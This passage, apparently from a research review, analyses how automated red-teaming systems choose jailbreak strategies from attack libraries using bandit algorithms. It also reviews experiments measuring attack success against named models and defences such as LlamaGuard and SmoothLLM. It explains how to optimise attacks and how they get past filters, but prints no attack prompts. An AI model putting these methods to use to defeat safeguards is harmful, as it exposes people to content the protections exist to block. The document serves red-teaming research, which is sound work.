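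A good learner does much better over a long run. One well-known method, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each arm by its average result plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as evidence about an arm accumulates, so the learner gradually stops trying arms that keep failing. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, but every weak arm adds its own term because the learner has to gather evidence against each one separately.

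When successes are rare, it takes many attempts to show that an operator is useless. An operator with a 3 percent success rate fails 99 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out one useless operator with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 99 attempts, and ruling out four takes about 400. Ruling out all four is impossible within a single goal's budget of 100 attempts, but feasible over 50 goals, which allow up to 5,000.

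If the search stops at its first success, a learner that starts afresh on each goal also sees only failures until the search ends, so it can learn only which operators have failed. To learn which ones work before then, it needs either graded scores that reward partial progress or results from other goals. *AdversaBench* has as many operators as iterations per prompt, so at best it could try each operator once on any one prompt, and it depends on the results it pools within a category.

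Pooling can also hide the value of a specialist operator. Suppose a quarter of the goals are resistant, and each attempt goes to a fresh goal. Averaged over all goals, the original operators succeed 2.25 percent of the time and the specialist 1.25 percent. A learner that maximizes average success would settle on an original operator and never break a resistant goal. Its regret would still be low, because regret compares it with the best single operator, which is also an original one and cannot break resistant goals.

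A contextual bandit learns which arm suits which kind of goal. The simplest version runs a separate learner for each category of goal. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that the upper bound on regret then grows with the square root of the number of categories, so six categories would make it about 2.4 times as large as one would. If the categories are too broad, the learner misses arms that work well only on certain goals, and if they are too narrow, it has too little data in each.

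Regret also counts every success equally, while a tester may want distinct failures. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant in which finding the same item twice earns nothing, so an arm can be excellent for a few plays and useless afterwards. One solution uses the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that an arm's next play will find something new from the share of its past plays that produced an item seen exactly once. A strategy with a low success rate can then be a better choice than the one with the highest rate, which may mostly be finding the same failure again.

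### Why a longer list takes more learning

Even the best learner loses more in the worst case when the library is larger. Suppose *K* strategies all succeed half the time, except one that succeeds slightly more often, by a margin ε. Telling that strategy apart from an ordinary one takes about 1/ε² attempts, so finding it among all *K* takes about *K*/ε². If the total number of trials, *T*, is smaller than this, the learner is mostly guessing and loses about ε expected successes per trial. The loss is greatest when ε is the largest margin the learner still can't detect, about √(*K*/*T*). Over *T* trials, this adds up to a loss of about √(*KT*).

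Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi formalize this argument and present algorithms whose regret is at most of the same order. √(*KT*) is therefore the *minimax* rate, the best guarantee any method can give against the least favourable set of success rates. Quadrupling the library doubles the guaranteed limit on lost successes. To keep that limit the same per trial, the number of trials must grow in proportion to the library.

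Worst-case guarantees are often very loose. Exp3, one of the algorithms that Shukla and colleagues use, has a regret of at most √(2*TK* ln *K*). With their 70 jailbreaks (*K*) and 9,036 training requests (*T*), the bound is about 2,300 lost successes, or 26 percentage points of success rate. A real library usually contains some strategies far better than the rest, and a learner finds those quickly. The bound is more useful for showing how the difficulty scales than for predicting how much a particular test will lose.

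Advice about which strategy to use can help, but regret still depends on the number of strategies, *K*. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, study a learner who gets recommendations from *N* experts, each following its own rule, and tries to do as well as the best expert. They prove that the minimax regret is of order √(*TK* log(*N*/*K*)). A tester can thus compare a very large number of selection rules with little added regret, because *N* appears only inside the logarithm, whereas *K* also appears outside it.

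### More options than trials

UCB starts by playing every arm once, which is impossible when the library has more strategies than the budget allows attempts. Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, showed that a learner should then choose a random subset of arms at the start and ignore the rest.

The result requires rewards between 0 and 1, which holds if success is scored 1 and failure 0. Each new arm's success rate must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the chance that it falls within ε of the best possible rate, μ*, must be roughly proportional to ε^β for small ε. The result depends on β, which is smaller when near-best arms are more common. If success rates are spread evenly between zero and μ*, β is 1.

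The right subset size balances two losses. The best of *K* randomly drawn arms falls short of μ* by about *K*^(−1/β), a loss of about *nK*^(−1/β) successes over *n* trials. Finding the best of the *K* arms loses roughly *K* more if β is above 1 or μ* equals 1. Setting the two losses equal gives a subset of order *n*^(β/(1+β)). The same size is right, apart from logarithmic factors, when β is exactly 1. When β and μ* are both below 1, finding the best arm loses more, so the subset should be smaller, of order *n*^(β/2).

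| β | Share of arms within 0.1 of the best | Subset size for 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 460 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The table assumes that μ* is below 1 and sets the unknown constants to 1, so it shows only how the subset should grow as good arms become rarer. Wang, Audibert and Munos also proved that no algorithm can have regret below the order of *n*^(β/(1+β)). Their method matches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, except when β and μ* are both below 1. It requires the value of β in advance, which a tester rarely knows. A second version doesn't require the number of trials in advance and adds new arms gradually.

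Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, found when a library becomes too large to try in full. They assume β = 1 and a best possible success rate of 1, but note that the results extend to other ranges. With *k* arms and *T* trials, every method has an average regret of at least the order of *k* or √*T*, whichever is smaller. Below √*T* arms, ordinary UCB is close to optimal. Above √*T*, its regret keeps growing with *k*, while UCB on a random subset of √*T* arms stays close to this minimum. For 10,000 trials, the threshold is about 100 strategies.

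Bayati and colleagues also found that a much simpler method often did better. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the best average so far. With few arms, this can go badly wrong because the learner can permanently abandon the best arm after one unlucky result. With many arms, it usually still has another that is nearly as good. For success-or-failure rewards over *T* trials, they proved that greedy choice on a random subset of about √*T* arms is close to optimal when the total number of arms, *k*, is at least √*T*. In a simulation with 300 arms and 8,000 trials, where the best arm depended on context, greedy choice on a subset beat all the alternatives. With only eight arms, taking a subset worked poorly and greedy choice became much worse.

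*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for several kinds of problem with many arms, and found that the theoretical disadvantage of greedy choice shrinks over shorter runs. That is encouraging for red-teaming, where runs are short, but greedy choice can get stuck on a poor strategy when the success rate is low. Suppose every strategy fails on its first try. All the averages are then zero, and the first strategy to succeed afterwards has the only positive average. Since an average that includes a success never returns to zero, the greedy learner uses that strategy for the rest of the run, even if its success was a fluke. A method that keeps exploring is therefore a better choice against a well-defended target.

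A random subset is also risky when only a few strategies work. A random ten of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran against GPT-OSS-120B would leave out the best attack two-thirds of the time, and both of the top two 44 percent of the time. The theory works best for libraries with thousands of entries, many of them variations on the same ideas, because a random sample is then likely to include something close to the best.

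Zymet and colleagues cite this literature for their practice of scoring 500 random combinations at each trial. Their method departs from the theory by drawing a new sample every time. A classical bandit would learn almost nothing this way, since it would rarely try the same arm twice. Their neural network can learn because it predicts the success of a new combination from similar ones already tried.

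A tester may also use the run to pick one strategy for later tests. The quality of that choice then matters more than successes during the run. Sampling more arms makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but harder to tell which is best. Carpentier and Valko describe this trade-off in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*.

### When an extra option can do harm

An extra strategy cannot hurt a tester who chooses perfectly and can ignore it without penalty. Every plan possible with the old library is still possible with the new one, so the best plan for the new library is at least as good. This is true even if the tester doesn't know the success rates, as long as they know which strategies are new.

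The √(*KT*) rate does not contradict this, because regret compares the learner with the best strategy in the current library. Suppose every strategy in a library succeeds 10 percent of the time. Then 1,000 trials produce 100 successes with no regret. If the tester adds a strategy that succeeds half the time, and the learner now gets 400 successes, its regret rises to 100 because the new strategy alone would have produced 500. But the learner has found four times as many failures of the target as before.

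A larger library therefore does harm only when the search departs from the ideal. The simplest example is choosing strategies at random, because the search then can't ignore any of them. A limited number of trials also does harm when the search must use some of them to find out which strategies to ignore. If a tester merges ten proven strategies with 90 untested ones and discards the records of past results, even the best possible learner will do worse on a short run than it would have with the original ten, unless the new strategies are about as good. Keeping the records would avoid this loss. Theorists of evolutionary algorithms study a similar problem, which is how to choose among operators.

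A selector trained on past results can also favor a strategy that was merely lucky, and this becomes more likely as the library grows. Suppose every strategy has a true success rate of 10 percent and the tester tries each on 20 goals. On average, the best-looking of five strategies will show a success rate of about 18 percent, and the best-looking of 50 will show about 27 percent. If the strategies do differ, the same effect can push a mediocre one above a good one. *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for software that learns which algorithm to use on each problem. A larger portfolio may contain a strong option for every problem, but the selector becomes more likely to overfit, meaning that it does well on its training problems and worse on new ones. In the worst case this happens even with a very simple selector, and the remedy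 is more training data.

The last kind of harm is interference, where one strategy worsens the results of the others. In the two-step goal above, an operator interferes by filling the pool of earlier attempts with poor examples. Even a strategy that the search never picks can interfere if a language model has to read its description before each choice, because this leaves fewer tokens for attempts.

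## Experiments that change how attacks are chosen from a fixed library

In theory, a large library does harm mainly because strategies are selected poorly. Several teams have measured this harm by running different selection policies on the same library. The gap between an uninformed policy and one that learns ranged from about three percentage points to more than 40, depending mainly on how much the strategies differed in strength and how many attempts the learning policy had.

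### Thirty attacks and five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* used the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt from published papers. For each goal, the selection policy orders the attacks, and the program runs them in turn until one succeeds or five have failed. The researchers measured each attack's past success on 50 goals from the AdvBench benchmark and tested the policies on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, another benchmark.

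They compared four policies. ASR Sort runs the attacks in order of past success rate, so the same five come first for every goal. LLM-guided Sort has a language model rank all 30 attacks based on the goal, the past success rates and short descriptions of the target and the attacks. Thompson Sampling starts from the past success rates and revises them after each goal. LLM-guided Online adjusts the language model's ranking using results from earlier goals.

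Thompson sampling is a bandit method that tries each option roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be the best. The program keeps a Beta distribution for each attack, with two parameters that work like counts of successes and failures. For an attack with past success rate *p*, the parameters start at 5*p* + 1 and 5(1 − *p*) + 1. Before each goal, the program draws a random success rate from each attack's distribution and sorts the attacks by those rates. After the goal, it adds 1 to the first parameter of an attack that succeeded and 1 to the second parameter of each attack that failed. An attack with a 60 percent success rate starts at 4 and 3, for an average of 57 percent. Three failures would take it to 4 and 6, for an average of 40 percent.

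With the multiplier of 5, the policy gives 50 past trials only as much weight as five. It can therefore drop an outdated ranking quickly, but it also reshuffles a good one. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling succeeded on 50 percent of goals at the first attempt, compared with 59 percent for the fixed historical order.

LLM-guided Online adapts much less to feedback. It gives 30 points to the attack that the language model ranks first, 29 to the second and so on, then adds the logarithm of (1 + successes) / (1 + failures). An attack that has failed 20 times and never succeeded loses only about three points, which lowers it by roughly three places. Feedback can therefore reorder attacks with similar ranks but can hardly move one from the bottom of the list to the top. This may be why shuffling the order of the goals changed the policy's results so little. Its success rate within five attempts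 varied by at most two percentage points, compared with two to eight for Thompson sampling.

The table shows the share of goals that each policy broke on GPT-5.2, with and without the past success rates.

| Policy | One attempt, with past data | One attempt, without | Five attempts, with past data | Five attempts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR Sort | 36% | 5% | 77% | 19% |
| LLM-guided Sort | 39% | 20% | 79% | 55% |
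| Thompson Sampling | 43% | 40% | 78% | 64% |
| LLM-guided Online | 44% | 32% | 80% | 61% |

With past data, the four policies were within three points of each other after five attempts, a difference too small to rank them on 100 goals. Without past data, Thompson sampling did best. Its 64 percent includes the first few goals, when it ordered the attacks at random, so it probably did better than that later in the run.

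The fixed historical order avoids dilution. If a tester added a 31st attack with a poor record, the search would never reach it within five attempts, and the results would stay the same. However, the tester must first collect the records. Running 30 attacks on 50 goals takes 1,500 runs, compared with about 260 attempts for the test on GPT-5.2. Each attack added to the library requires another 50 runs before the tester can rank it.

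### A baseline that depends on one order

Without past data, ASR Sort has nothing to sort by, and the paper describes the result as random ordering. But the figures don't look like an average over random orders. The success rate rose from 15 percent after one attempt to 72 percent after three on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 18 to 62 percent on Gemma-4-26B.

When attacks are tried in random order, the average success rate after three attempts can be at most three times the rate after one, because the second and third attacks are no more likely than the first to work on the goal. It is lower than that if some goals are vulnerable to several attacks. The limits would be 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 54 percent for Gemma-4-26B. A single run with a fresh shuffle for each goal could exceed them by luck, but the gap on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too wide to make that likely.

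A fixed order, with a weak attack first and a strong one second or third, would easily explain the figures. That order may have arisen because sorting a list by a score that every item shares usually leaves the list unchanged. The results on GPT-5.2 are within the limit, but they presumably came from the same procedure. If so, the 19 percent is the result for one arbitrary order, and another order could have scored much higher or lower.

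The researchers could calculate the true average without more queries, because they measured how many of the 30 attacks failed on each goal. If *s* of the 30 attacks succeed on a goal, five attacks drawn at random include at least one of them with probability 1 − C(30 − *s*, 5) / C(30, 5), where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *n*. This probability is 17 percent if one attack works, 43 percent if three do and 89 percent if ten do. Averaging it over the 100 goals would give the right baseline.

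Until then, the 58-point gap between 77 and 19 percent is a poor measure of how much past data help. Thompson sampling gives a better measure because, without past data, it doesn't depend on an arbitrary order of attacks. Past data raised its success rate within five attempts from 64 to 78 percent, although the 64 percent figure appears to come from a single run.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, as another baseline. It also advises researchers to keep the outcome for every request, so that readers can see which goals succeeded only because of the attack.

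### When a defence changes the ranking

The researchers also tested the policies on GPT-5.2 with three defences, still using success rates measured without the defences. The table shows the share of goals for which an attack succeeded within five attempts.

| Defence | ASR Sort | LLM-guided Sort | Thompson Sampling | LLM-guided Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62% | 67% |
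| SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 19% | 28% | 25% | 35% |

The historical order lost 58 points under LlamaGuard because the filter stopped many attacks and the best of those that still worked had ranked seventh, outside the historical top five. LLM-guided Online reached 35 percent with the same library and budget, so at least 16 of the 58 lost points came from the outdated order. The other 42 may reflect real protection, or attacks that none of the policies tried in time.

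Thompson sampling recovered only six points. It made more than 440 attempts over the 100 goals, but the great majority failed, and failures spread over 30 attacks provide little evidence about which one is best. Online learning is therefore slowest against a strong defence, which is also where an old ranking is most likely to be wrong.

Against Backtranslation, a defence that tries to reconstruct the real request behind a disguised one, the historical order broke 12 percent of goals at the first attempt and LLM-guided Sort broke 31 percent, before either had received any feedback. Sort's ranking model was given a description of the target but not the defence, so it could not have chosen attacks to suit Backtranslation. It probably did better because it varied the order from goal to goal. Its instructions also told it to put dissimilar attacks near the top, which protects the search if one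 kind of attack stops working.

SmoothLLM, which checks whether an attack survives small changes to its text, lowered every policy's success rate by 23 to 26 points and left the rates within four points of each other. A defence can therefore make a target much harder to break without making the old ranking much worse.

A tester who prunes a library using old results may remove an attack that would be useful in the next test, which is a reason to keep some low-ranked attacks in reserve. Benchmarks that select attacks by past success face the same risk. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the versions of each attack that worked best across the models its developers tried. According to its documentation, some of the older attacks may work less well on newer models. The benchmark also excludes any model used to tune the attacks, because the chosen versions would suit that model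 too well.

Choosing attacks based on results from another model can still work much better than choosing at random. Zymet and colleagues trained a bandit on Llama-3-70B and used it on Mistral-7B without retraining. It succeeded in 56 percent of trials, compared with 57 percent for a bandit trained on Mistral-7B itself. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25 percent of trials on Llama-3-70B, compared with 45 percent for one trained on Llama-3-70B and 9 percent for random choice. Shukla and colleagues found that preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model worked nearly as well on the 27-billion-parameter version. When they used preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B to attack Grok, a commercial model, they succeeded on only 21 percent of requests.

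### Choosing from thousands of tactics

The tactics Zymet and colleagues used come from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which collected them from logs of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers extracted 105,438 examples of tactics and grouped similar ones into 5,688 clusters. Their attack program, WildTeaming, draws a few tactics at random for each attempt and has a language model combine them with the request.

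The WildTeaming researchers compared their method with PAIR, in which the attacker invents and refines its own attacks without a library. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 80 percent of goals and PAIR on 79 percent. The researchers then gave each method 30 attempts per goal and measured the share of goals on which it found at least one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks. The average of those five shares was 60 percent for WildTeaming and 45 percent for PAIR. On Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, the averages were 88 and 60 percent. The methods differ in more than the library, but the results suggest that a large pool of tactics is more useful for finding further weaknesses than for finding the first.

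An even simpler change is to always include one tactic known to be strong and draw the rest at random. When WildTeaming did this, the average number of queries per successful attack on Vicuna-7B fell from 3.4 to 2.5. The share of goals with a successful attack rose from 92.7 to 95.1 percent, probably a difference of one goal, since the percentages fit a set of 41. A tester can therefore recover some of the loss from random choice without learning which tactics to choose.

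Zymet and colleagues replaced the random draw with their neural bandit. They ran 10,000 trials on each of three older open-weight targets, with one request and one tactic per trial. They tested two settings of the bandit, a "subtle" one that explores more and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has worked. Random choice succeeded in 25, 9 and 18 percent of trials on the three targets, and the aggressive bandit succeeded in 57, 45 and 56 percent.

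| Target | Measure | Random | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Successful attacks | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 |
| | Different requests among them | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| | Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Successful attacks | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 |
| | Different requests among them | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

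Much of the aggressive bandit's gain came from breaking the same requests repeatedly. On Llama-3-70B, it had five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22 percent more distinct requests, so it succeeded more than four times, on average, on each request it broke. The program blocks an exact combination of request and tactic once it has succeeded, but it allows the same request with another tactic. On all three targets, the subtle bandit broke more distinct requests than the aggressive one, despite having far fewer successes. The subtle setting is therefore better for finding out which requests a model will answer.

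The aggressive bandit's successes included between 1.8 and 3.3 times as many different tactics as the random search's, but they concentrated on fewer subjects, particularly medicine and health. On Llama-3-70B, the average similarity between successful requests, where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.15 for both random choice and the subtle bandit and 0.24 for the aggressive bandit. On Mistral-7B, similarity between the aggressive bandit's successful requests rose steadily from 0.15 in the first 500 successes to 0.33 near the end of the run.

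The concentration on health could reflect a real weakness in the targets or errors by the judge. A bandit selects a subject more often when the judge marks attacks on it as successful, even if the judge is wrong.

The headline result in Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, that adaptive choice more than doubled the success rate, applies only to the aggressive setting. In the subtle setting, adaptive choice raised success by 35 to 77 percent, depending on the target.

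The researchers also report that the aggressive bandit broke every HarmBench goal on Mistral-7B and 93 percent on Llama-3-70B, more than any published method in their comparison. As Help Net Security points out, the bandit had 150 attempts per goal after 10,000 training trials, and the figures for the other methods came from earlier publications. The comparison also doesn't include a baseline that picks tactics at random for 150 attempts. If a random tactic had a 2 percent chance of breaking a goal, 150 tries would break it 95 percent of the time. The HarmBench result is therefore weak evidence of how much the bandit's choices mattered.

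### What happens when there are more combinations

Zymet and colleagues argue that random choice would become less effective as people added tactics or combined them in more ways, because the number of possibilities would grow quickly. They did not test this claim, and the earlier calculation for random choice suggests that it is wrong unless the new options are worse than the old ones.

Their own results also support this. In a second experiment, each attack combined a request with three tactics instead of one, which multiplied the number of possible combinations by about 177 million. With random choice, the number of successes fell only slightly, from 2,521 to 2,503 on Mistral-7B and from 1,830 to 1,771 on Llama-3.3-70B.

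The aggressive bandit lost more, with its successes on Llama-3.3-70B falling from 5,579 to 3,711, or from 56 to 37 percent of trials. On Mistral-7B, they fell only from 5,673 to 5,414, but the researchers had also made that bandit less exploratory, so the two runs are harder to compare. In a larger space, a bandit has to learn more from the same number of trials, whereas random search doesn't learn at all. The bandit still did far better than random choice on both targets.

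The bandit's success rate was lower with three tactics than with one, but its successes on Llama-3.3-70B covered more distinct requests (2,725, up from 1,900). Using three tactics changes the attacks themselves as well as the number of combinations, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Raising the number of random combinations the bandit scores before each trial from 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 increased computation but did not improve its final success rate. This fits the theory that a random subset is enough when a large library contains many similar options.

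### When good selection matters most

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system that competed in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where some teams built coding assistants and others attacked them. In a simulation of the contest, they first ran 200 conversations, divided equally among seven strategies. They then ran 200 more with each of four planners. Round-robin kept rotating through the strategies, while the other three planners used the results so far to choose. Epsilon-greedy chose the strategy with the best record 70 percent of the time and otherwise picked at random. The table shows the share of conversations in which the attack succeeded.

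| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson Sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

The planners that learned had little to gain on Llama 3.1 8B, because six of the seven strategies succeeded at least 79 percent of the time under round-robin. Their lead of six or seven points could be chance. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, they gained between 28 and 42 points, far too much to be chance. How much rotating through a library lowers the success rate therefore depends on how much its strategies differ in effectiveness against that target.

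Horal and colleagues also tested planners that chose among ten categories of harmful goal. Five of the strategies used these categories, and each planner learned about each strategy separately, so it had 50 combinations to explore in at most 200 conversations. Round-robin succeeded in 84 percent of conversations and the learning planners in 85 to 87.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UCB used the categories almost equally often because it never had enough evidence to rule any out.

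*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) varied both the quality of the strategies and the selection policy, using a library of ten attack styles. With an ordinary language model writing the attacks, switching from random to bandit selection raised success on Llama 3.1 8B from 38.5 to 50.9 percent at one attempt per goal. With a specialist attacker trained for each style, the same switch raised it only from 55.8 to 58.7 percent. Better strategies may have reduced the loss from choosing at random.

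The evidence for this is weak because the test had only 104 goals and the smaller gain was just three goals. Even the larger gain could be due to chance. The researchers also counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which would include some harmless replies.

They suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose each target's weaknesses, but two bandits often chose different styles for the same target. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects 71 percent of the time and historical scenarios 6 percent, while UCB used dialects 10 percent of the time and historical scenarios 35 percent. Epsilon-greedy may have found one style that worked and stopped searching for a better one. A tester who pruned the library by how often a bandit used each style would keep different styles depending on the bandit.

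Shukla and colleagues had the largest set of targets. Their bandits tried one of 70 jailbreaks on each of 9,036 training requests, and the researchers then tested the learned preferences on 1,239 new requests. Thompson sampling beat uniform random choice by an average of 37 points across 15 open-weight models. With five different jailbreaks per request, the best bandits succeeded on about 97 percent of requests.

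Choosing jailbreaks at random from this library may have been no better than using none. Thompson sampling averaged 85 percent when the training and test requests came from different subject areas, and results in that version were within about six points of the main test. Subtracting its 37-point lead over random choice gives an estimate of 42 to 54 percent for random choice, compared with 44 percent for unmodified requests. Only 16 of the 70 jailbreaks averaged 60 percent or more, and the worst averaged 5 percent.

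The bandits also beat the best single jailbreak, libertas, which averaged 73 percent success. They did so largely by choosing different jailbreaks for different targets. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, libertas succeeded on 6 percent of requests and Thompson sampling on 49 percent.

The tester's choice of learning method makes a large difference. In the test with different subject areas, a method that tried all 70 jailbreaks on every training request averaged 86 percent, only two points more than Thompson sampling, and used 70 times as many queries. Exp3 averaged 73 percent. The three contextual bandits, which choose according to the content of the request, averaged between 47 and 70 percent. Shukla and colleagues could not fully explain why the extra information did not help. It may be because these bandits had to estimate how each jailbreak's success depends on the request, even though a few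 jailbreaks worked well on nearly every request.

A simpler method would be to try all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests, which takes about as many queries as the bandits used, and keep the one that succeeds most often. The researchers object that an unlucky order of requests could make this method choose a poor jailbreak. They searched for an order that would cause this failure and found one for Llama-3.1-70B, in which the method picked a jailbreak that succeeded on 5 percent of test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67 percent. If the tester chose the 129 requests at random, a jailbreak with a 5 percent success rate would have almost no chance of beating one with a rate near 67 percent. The simple method might then do nearly as well as the best bandit.

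### Separating library size from quality

Comparing policies on one library shows how much poor selection reduces effectiveness at that size. It does not show whether a smaller library would have done better, or whether the loss grows with the library. Testing either would require changing the number of attacks while keeping their average quality the same, which none of these experiments did.

RedTWIZ grew from four strategies and no planner in the first tournament to seven strategies and a planner in the second. Its success rate rose from 27.8 percent of conversations to 34.9 percent. The defending teams were also changing their models, so the improvement could have come from the new strategies, the planner or different opponents. In the third tournament, the rate fell to 12.3 percent against stronger defences, even though the team had added the planner for categories.

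Shukla and colleagues changed their library in two ways, both of which also changed its quality. In one experiment, they removed the best jailbreaks until only the worst ten remained. Several bandit algorithms still succeeded on about half of the requests. Random choice fell to about 20 percent, less than half the rate from sending the requests unmodified, so choosing at random from a poor library can be much worse than using no library.

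The other experiment varied how many of the 16 best jailbreaks were in the library, from none to all, and always kept the remaining 54. The bandits' average success hardly changed, so those 54 must have included good substitutes for most targets. The result also suggests that 16 extra options do little harm to a learner with thousands of training requests, but it does not show how much they would reduce the success of a search with only 100 attempts.

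Shukla and colleagues already have the data for a better experiment. They recorded how every jailbreak performed on all 11,279 requests and all 15 targets. Because the targets' replies were deterministic, a simulated search could look up each result and get the same one as a live search. Researchers could therefore run the experiment described earlier without querying the targets again, using randomly drawn libraries of 5, 10, 20 and 40 jailbreaks and budgets from a few attempts to several thousand.

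## Experiments on libraries that store and retrieve strategies

A system can also cope with a large library by looking up only a few strategies for each goal. These systems usually write their own libraries by summarising past attempts, so the library grows during the test. Most of the red-teaming evidence suggests that this growth helps. But the quality of the strategies nearly always changed along with their number, and one system did worse when it stopped discarding weak entries.

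### How retrieval works

AutoDAN-Turbo, first published in 2024, began this approach in red-teaming. It discovers strategies during its own attacks and stores them for later goals. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, AutoDAN-Turbo made 60,000 calls to language models to build its library before the test, and then about 8 per goal on Llama-3.1-70B. TAP, a tree search that keeps no library, made about 762 per goal, so AutoDAN-Turbo would use fewer calls overall only in tests with more than about 80 goals. PAIR made 26 per goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo would need more than 3,000 goals to use fewer calls than PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 67 percent of goals, and TAP and PAIR each succeeded on 60 percent.

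Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, describe a later system that starts with an empty library and works like this:

1. The attacker writes an attempt, and the judge scores the target's reply from 1 to 10.
2. A language model summarises the attempt as a strategy, with a name, a description, some guidance and an example.
3. The system puts the strategy in one of three stores: successful (a score of 10), promising (above 5 but below 10) or failed (5 or less).
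4. An embedding model converts the goal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system files the strategy under that vector.
5. For a new goal, the system computes another vector and finds the stored ones closest to it in direction, a measure called cosine similarity. It retrieves the three nearest strategies from each store.
6. The attacker reads those nine strategies and writes its next attempt.

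A larger store helps because the nearest stored goal will usually be more like the new one. But a system that summarises every attempt will describe the same idea many times. If the store holds three versions of each strategy, nine retrieved entries will contain only about three different strategies.

Similarity can also predict usefulness poorly. ASTRA files each strategy under the goal that the attacker was pursuing, which assumes that a strategy will suit goals on related subjects. Suppose the subject made no difference, so that choosing the nearest strategies was much like choosing at random, and one in five stored strategies would work on a new goal. The nine nearest would then include at least one that worked 87 percent of the time. If the store doubled in size and none of the new entries worked, the figure would fall to 61 percent. If similarity predicted usefulness perfectly, the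 system would never retrieve the useless entries, so they would do no harm.

The last problem is the length of the attacker's prompt. Each retrieved strategy adds text, and a long prompt may make the attacker less likely to use the helpful parts. The added length depends on how many strategies the system retrieves, so the library can grow without making this problem worse.

### What ASTRA's stores contribute

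Liu and colleagues gave ASTRA up to ten queries for each of 400 HarmBench goals. Across five targets, it succeeded on 71.9 percent of the goals on average, compared with 48.5 percent when it retrieved nothing. When they removed one store at a time, the average fell to 58.6 percent without the successful strategies, 65.3 percent without the promising ones and 65.4 percent without the failed ones.

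Even a strategy that never works can improve a library if the attacker knows that it doesn't work. In ASTRA, each failed strategy comes with an explanation of what went wrong, which the attacker can use to avoid repeating the mistake. In a library that the search samples at random, failed strategies would only waste attempts.

However, the drop may have occurred simply because the attacker read fewer strategies. Removing a store probably left its three places empty, so the attacker would have read six strategies instead of nine. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues kept all three stores and varied the number of strategies retrieved. The table shows the share of goals broken in both experiments for the two targets they have in common.

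| Stores used | Strategies retrieved | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 93.8% | 86.0% |
| All three | 6 | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| No failed strategies | probably 6 | 86.3% | 81.0% |
| No promising strategies | probably 6 | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| No successful strategies | probably 6 | 79.0% | 72.3% |
| None | 0 | 60.8% | 60.0% |

Removing the failed strategies had almost exactly the same effect as retrieving six strategies from all three stores. On these two targets, the failed strategies may therefore have helped only by giving the attacker more to read, and three additional successful strategies might have worked as well. The successful strategies contributed more than that, because without them the success rate was 7 to 9 points lower than with six strategies from all three stores.

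Retrieving more strategies raised the success rate up to about nine strategies. On GPT-4o, it rose from 60.8 percent with no strategies to 78.8 percent with three, 86.5 with six and 93.8 with nine. It was 92.5 percent with twelve and 93.0 with fifteen, a difference of a few goals from the result with nine. Gemini-2.5-Flash levelled off in the same way. There is no sign that retrieving up to fifteen strategies distracted the attacker.

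The same figures give a rough estimate of how much near-duplicates could reduce the success rate. If duplicates added nothing and each strategy appeared three times among the nine retrieved, success on GPT-4o would fall from about 94 percent to about 79 percent. ASTRA's stores were probably too small for duplicates to be this common. After 5,000 queries, each store held at most about 100 strategies, so most attempts cannot have added a separate entry.

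The attacker's success depends on the kind of text it is given as well as the amount. When Liu and colleagues gave it raw records of earlier attempts without the summaries, average success fell from 71.9 to 61.7 percent. This is the closest the study comes to showing that irrelevant text does harm, though the raw records may also have lacked the guidance that made the summaries useful.

The experiments do not show whether similarity is a good way to choose strategies. The version without retrieval gives the attacker no strategies, so comparing against it measures the value of having some. Comparing the nine nearest strategies with nine random ones would show whether the vectors help and indicate how much harm useless entries could do.

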